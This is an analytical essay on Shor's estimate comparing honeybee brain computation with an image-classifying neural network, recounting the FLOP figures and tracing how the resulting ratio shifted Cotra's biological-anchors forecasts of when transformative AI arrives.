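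Five seconds is probably too long for one look at a picture. MaBouDi and colleagues trained 20 bees to tell coloured discs apart and filmed them hovering in front of each disc before landing or turning away. They grouped the response times into half-second intervals to see how accuracy changed with time. The bees accepted the correct colour faster than the wrong one, and took longer to accept a disc when the colours were harder to tell apart.

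The maze was a different task, with four pictures to compare and little visible detail, so a bee may well have spent several seconds on it. The bee's computation is proportional to the time it takes, so the ratio would fall from 20 to 4 if it needed only one second. High-speed video of bees in the second chamber would replace Shor's guess with a measurement, and this seems to be the easiest way to improve the estimate.

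### Training and compression

All of these ratios leave out training, and including it would reverse the result. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a larger image classifier. It takes about 1e10 FLOP to classify a picture and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

Training ResNet-12 took at least roughly 6e15 FLOP, based on its training schedule. Lee and colleagues trained it for 60 rounds of 1,000 practice problems. Each problem had five categories, with six test pictures and at least one example per category, so the network processed at least 2.1 million pictures. Training on a picture takes about three times as much computation as classifying it, because training also involves working back through the layers to calculate how to adjust each parameter.

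A bee made about 80 training visits of at most 30 seconds each. At 4e9 FLOP/s, that comes to about 1e13 FLOP, or 600 times less than the network used. Counting the bee's whole brain continuously for three days still gives only about 3e15 FLOP. Neither figure includes any computation attributed to the bee's evolution.

Whether the comparison should include training depends on its purpose. For Cotra's forecast, the right comparison is with the computation needed to run the network, because Cotra estimates training separately. For the broader question of whether bees or networks make better use of computation, excluding training leaves out the network's largest use of it.

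Engineers can often shrink a network with little loss of accuracy, and Lee and colleagues weren't trying to make theirs small. Wibowo and colleagues replaced ResNet-12 with a lighter design that uses 1.5e8 multiply-adds instead of 5.25e8. On a benchmark that tests learning new categories without forgetting old ones, the lighter design averaged 66.5% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for their ResNet-12 version. (They write that the lighter design cuts computation by a factor of 5.7, but the counts in their table give 3.5.) A similar saving on the bees' task would raise the ratio from 20 to about 70.

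They also stored the network's numbers in 8 bits instead of the usual 32, with similar accuracy. This reduces the work in each operation but not the number of operations. It shouldn't affect the ratio, because Carlsmith's simplest estimate for synapses already assumes that 8 bits are precise enough for a brain.

### Checks against human vision

Shor knew that counting all of the mushroom bodies might be unfair to bees, and turned to Carlsmith's comparison of image classifiers with the human visual cortex. Carlsmith guessed that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex to classify images. Shor suggested that the same percentages might apply to a bee's mushroom bodies.

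If they do, the bee needs between 6e7 and 2e9 FLOP per choice. That is 3 to 100 times Shor's figure for the network, so on Shor's numbers the bee is still less efficient. Compared with the recounted 1e9 FLOP, the bee needs between about a sixteenth as much and twice as much, so the check no longer supports the claim that the bee is less efficient. The borrowed percentages are still a weak basis for any conclusion about bees, and Carlsmith gives little weight to the original comparison because nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex is doing.

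One can also try the comparison directly on people, by assuming that an image classifier does the work of one part of the brain and scaling up. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, has about 0.3% of the brain's neurons. Suppose it classifies ten pictures per second. If each takes as much computation as ResNet-152 uses, the whole brain comes to:

1e10 FLOP × 10 per second / 0.003 ≈ 3e13 FLOP/s

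CoAtNet-7, a more accurate classifier from 2021, needs about 2.6e12 FLOP for each picture. The same sum then gives about 9e15 FLOP/s.

Both results fall within Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the human brain, but they differ by a factor of 260. The assumption behind them is also doubtful. The primary visual cortex does much more than label still pictures, which makes the estimates too low, but people also use other parts of the brain to recognise objects, which makes them too high. Compared with Cotra's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, the first result implies that the network is about 30 times more efficient than the brain, and the second implies that it is about nine times less efficient.

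## What the ratio was taken to say about AI timelines

When Shor put the factor of 1,000 into Cotra's forecast, the median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to about 2035. Shor thought the comparison was too uncertain to justify such a big change and suggested 2045. Rohin Shah reached roughly the same date by arguing that a network built for one task should outperform an animal that does many.

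### From 1,000 to 2035

Dividing Carlsmith's range for the human brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, by 1,000 gives 1e10 to 1e14 FLOP/s for a transformative model. Shor entered this range into Cotra's timelines model and left everything else at Cotra's best guesses.

The top of Shor's new range is 100 times smaller than Cotra's central estimate of 1e16, and the middle, 1e12, is 10,000 times smaller. Shor understates the difference by calling the range "somewhat smaller". The bee comparison accounts for a factor of 1,000. The rest arises because Cotra had made the model ten times bigger than the brain, mostly to allow for clumsy human design, while Shor started from the brain itself. Dropping the allowance is reasonable, since it was Cotra's guess at the quantity Shor was trying to measure. But keeping it and dividing 1e16 by 1,000 gives 1e13 and a later date than 2035.

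A rough calculation gives a similar shift. The computation needed for training in Cotra's model grows as about the 1.8 power of model size, so a model 10,000 times smaller takes 7.2 orders of magnitude less. According to Alexander's 2026 review on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected the effective computation available for training, which counts better algorithms as extra computation, to grow about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, it takes 13 years to grow by 7.2 orders of magnitude. With the recounted ratio of 20 instead of 1,000, the transformative model needs 5e13 FLOP/s, and the same calculation brings the date forward by only about seven years.

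Part of this reduction comes from Cotra's assumption that a smaller model also needs less data, rather than from the bee comparison. The network in Shor's comparison was small but needed far more pictures than a bee. A reader of Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) suggested that evolution may have built brains bigger than they would need to be if data were plentiful, because an animal can get more data only by living longer or taking in more per second. A network's designers can instead make up for a small network with a lot of data. Another reader objected that learning quickly from the same data is what makes a system intelligent, so the bigger learner keeps an advantage. If the first reader is right, the bee uses some of its extra computation to learn from only 80 visits, and a transformative model that had to learn from scarce data would need extra computation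 too.

Shor was surprised that the bees did not do better than the network, and this was part of the reason for moving to an earlier date at all. The advice to move no earlier than 2045 is a judgement about how much to trust the comparison, not a calculation.

### Whether the result supports the method

Shor also concluded that the comparison somewhat validates biological anchors, because a gap of three orders of magnitude is comparable to the uncertainty in estimates of brain computation. Shor argued that a much larger gap would have made the approach suspect.

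The difference of three orders of magnitude is larger than the uncertainty in Carlsmith's estimate, which is two orders of magnitude in either direction. Cotra's allowance had implied that the network would need ten times as much compute as the bee, but it needed about a thousand times less. The result therefore differed from the prediction by four orders of magnitude, enough to move the forecast by 15 years.

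With the network's figure corrected, the bee and the network could use the same amount of compute. The correction therefore weakens Shor's case for an earlier date, but it supports the method by strengthening the case that brains and models are comparable.

Shor gives no threshold for what result would have counted against the method. Karnofsky suggests comparing AI models with animals that have brains of similar size. If the models seem more capable, the forecast may overestimate how big a transformative model has to be, and if they seem less capable, it may underestimate it. This is a sensible way to adjust the forecast, but it can't refute the method, because any ratio would be adopted as the new conversion rate between brains and models.

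It would have been awkward, though, if a network with a few thousand parameters had matched the bees, or if no network of any size had. Neither happened. Shor's arithmetic example shows that a badly chosen comparison can be off by a factor of a quadrillion, so a ratio between 20 and 1,000 is some support.

The bigger problem is that the method works only if the ratio is roughly the same for different tasks, and Shor measured it for only one. If bees were 1,000 times more efficient than machines at finding their way home, the ratio for the image task would be a poor guide to a model meant to do most of what people do.

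### A specialist against a generalist

Shah liked the post but thought the comparison favoured the network. ResNet-12 only classifies images, while a bee's brain also has to keep the bee alive. Bees also use their vision for other tasks, such as detecting movement and judging depth. Shah also suspected that bees could cope with very different kinds of image, such as stylised drawings, and that the network couldn't.

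If specialists are more efficient than generalists, as this objection holds, a transformative model might also be a specialist, and so need much less computation than a human. Shah thought this was somewhat true, but he expected transformative tasks to require a fairly broad understanding of the world, which would make the saving much smaller than for a picture classifier. He divided the factor of 1,000 by about 50, to get 20, and estimated, in what he called a wild guess, that this would still bring the date forward to about 2045.

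Shor had already written that breadth was probably what biased the comparison most against bees, but didn't know how to adjust for it. Shor credited the point to Shah and the researcher Carl Shulman. In the comments, another reader recalled that bees' abilities were surprisingly narrow and that they were bad at abstract shapes. Shor sided with Shah on this, because bees had done well at telling symmetrical shapes from asymmetrical ones and so could plausibly manage stylised pictures.

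Shah's 20 equals the recounted ratio only by coincidence. The two corrections are independent, and both could apply. Dividing the recounted 20 by Shah's 50 gives 0.4, which means a transformative model would need 2.5 times as much computation as a brain, or 2.5e15 FLOP/s. That is a quarter of Cotra's 1e16 and, by the rough calculation above, would bring the date forward by about two years.

The objection became less prominent as the result spread. In his August 2021 summary of Cotra's report, Karnofsky used the bee study to support the claim that the framework fits what AI systems could already do. He mentions the factor of 1,000 only in a footnote, where he says it might mean that Cotra's estimates are too conservative. He also says there that Shor doesn't address the wider range of things bees do, which is a little unfair, since Shor raised the problem but left it unsolved. A reader who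 skipped the footnote would have concluded that bees and models of similar size were about equal, which isn't what Shor found.

### Finding the way home

The most obvious ability the comparison left out is navigation. Marshall and Barron (2024), in *Are Transformers Truly Foundational for Robotics?*, contrast bees with robots controlled by transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons and, they infer from the fruit fly's brain, fewer than half a billion synapses, while the transformers they discuss have 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. The bee can still navigate over several kilometres, collect pollen and nectar, and communicate with its hive mates. It learns to find its way in about 20 minutes of practice flights around the hive.

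The bee's efficiency has been attributed to the structure of its brain. A transformer starts with a largely uniform structure and has to learn everything from data, while an insect's brain has specialised parts, including one that computes the bee's heading from polarised light in the sky.

Marshall also works for Opteran Technologies, a company that develops navigation software based on insect brains, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't directly test a bee against a robot. Its bias is also the opposite of Shor's, because it counts the parameters a model uses for language but doesn't count language among the model's abilities. The contrast is also smaller in computation than in parameters. An 8-billion-parameter transformer uses about two FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) or each step of an action, or about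 1.6e10 FLOP in total. Shor's estimate for the whole bee brain is 1.3e10 FLOP/s. A robot taking ten such steps a second would use about 12 times as much computation as a bee, a difference well within the uncertainty of the bee estimate.

Even so, Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024), specialists in the field, wrote in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* that no artificial system rivalled bees in how efficiently they learn to navigate and how well they generalise.

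A small drone has since closed part of the gap. Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, copied the short flights that bees make around the hive before they start foraging. The drone flies loops around its starting point and takes panoramic pictures, tracking its position by adding up its movements. A neural network then learns to estimate the direction and distance home from a picture. After a longer trip, the drone uses the record of its movements to fly straight back. Errors build up in that record, so the drone may miss by several metres, and the network guides it the rest of the way.

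The two networks take up 3.4 and 42 kilobytes, whereas ResNet-12's parameters take up about 48 megabytes at the usual 32 bits each. The drone got within half a metre of home on every flight of 30 to 110 metres, and on 70% of flights of 200 to 600 metres in windy conditions. The 600 metres include a lot of wandering, and the straight flight back was only about 150 metres.

Ou and colleagues report memory rather than FLOP, but the hardware sets an upper limit on compute. The networks ran easily on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer that performs very roughly 1e10 FLOP/s, about as much as Shor's estimate for the whole bee.

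If each of the bee's abilities needed only a network like this, a machine that combined them all might still use less computation than the bee, and Shah's factor of 50 would be too generous to bees. But the drone does much less than a bee. It can learn only one home, and a separate controller keeps it in the air. It also sees far more sharply, with about 350,000 pixels in each panorama, compared with roughly 20,000 for a bee's two eyes. At the largest outdoor site, the researchers had to put objects on the ground as landmarks.

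The referees raised similar doubts in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). One pointed out that returning to a known place is an easier problem than making a map, so the memory that mapping systems need isn't a fair comparison. The same referee complained that the training had been done on a laptop, where the larger network took 30 minutes. Ou and colleagues then tested training on the drone itself, which also worked in a 10-metre indoor arena. In another report, a referee questioned whether saving memory matters much, since memory cards have been cheap for years, and suggested that computation and energy would be more important. A comparison with bees would also need a figure for computation, which Ou and colleagues could supply by counting the operations in their two networks. That would give a second ratio alongside the one for pictures.

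### How the forecast has fared

In 2022, Cotra's own median moved to about 2040. Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts lists this as a personal judgement, separate from the biological anchors model.

By February 2026 Alexander thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible. In his Astral Codex Ten review, he attributed most of the error to the forecast of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 1.3 times more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 3.0, according to Epoch AI's data. Together with faster growth in computing power, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. In 2025 John Crox put the newer growth rates into a later version of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson and got a median date of 2030.

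Cotra had taken the rate from a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra lowered it further, reasoning that researchers make the fastest progress on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Alexander says progress was instead faster at the frontier, where there was more left to improve.

Faster growth also makes the bee study matter less. At 10.7-fold a year, Shor's full factor of 1,000 shortens the timeline by about seven years instead of 13, because developers would soon be able to build the larger model anyway.

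Alexander considers the rest of the method largely sound. A reply on the forum LessWrong disagreed, arguing that a forecast can't be trusted when some of its inputs are nonsense, such as an estimate of evolution's computation in which nematode worms account for most of the total. It also argued that recent progress owed a lot to letting AI systems reason for longer before they answer, which Cotra's model left out. Alexander thinks this change was too small to explain the error. But it complicates comparisons like Shor's, because the same system can now use very different amounts of computation on the same question. In Shor's comparison, the network used a fixed amount of computation per picture, and only the bee could take longer to decide.

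Cotra had estimated that human designs were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one, using comparisons such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. David Schneider-Joseph, commenting on the review, objected that most of these comparisons had little to do with machine learning and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. This is the criticism that bears most directly on the bee study. Alexander repeated it in *Open Thread 422* and asked whether everyone had missed it.

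The bee study is the kind of evidence he found missing, because it used a network from 2019 and the result would have been different with the networks of 1999. It also suggests that Cotra's penalty was too large. On Shor's figures, the network is three orders of magnitude better than the brain, and with both the recount and Shah's adjustment, it is worse by only 0.4 orders of magnitude. But the study is a single measurement of a narrow network, and because the result depends on the network's date, the 2019 ratio is a poor guide to the models of 2026 if algorithms keep improving.

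The later forecasts are mostly earlier than Shor's, although they don't all predict the same event:

| Forecast | Made in | What it predicts | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 |
| Shor's substitution | 2021 | Transformative AI | about 2035 |
| Shor's advice | 2021 | Transformative AI | 2045 |
| Cotra's judgement | 2022 | Transformative AI | about 2040 |
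| Davidson's model, newer growth rates | 2025 | Human-level general AI | 2030 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | early 2026 | AI worth more to a leading lab than its programmers | mid-2028 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2026 | AI worth more to a leading lab than its programmers | mid-2030 |

The last two come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its dates slightly earlier again. Cotra said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that in the early 2030s AI would probably be better than the best human experts at any remote computer work. Of the three dates in Shor's post, 2035 now looks closest. Faster growth accounts for the newer dates without any change in the size of the model, so this should not be credited to the bee comparison.

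Some newer evidence about model size doesn't depend on insects. In *Hurtling through 2026*, published in August 2026, Cotra compares a frontier model with a ten-year-old child at a Pokémon game. The model finished in about 50 hours of play, which Cotra thinks is close to what the child would need. Cotra estimates the child's brain at 1e15 FLOP/s and the model at perhaps 4e11 FLOP per token. The model would have to process 2,500 tokens per second to use as much computation as the child, so Cotra judges it significantly more efficient at learning the game.

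This is Shor's comparison again, with a person in place of the bee and a general-purpose model in place of ResNet-12, so Shah's objection is much weaker here. Prior knowledge is a bigger problem than it was with the bees, because the model may have learned from the many Pokémon guides on the internet. But at 25 tokens a second, such a model uses 1e13 FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Cotra assumed in 2020 that a transformative model would need. Cotra wrote that it isn't transformative yet, but also wrote in the same post that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "really could be this year".
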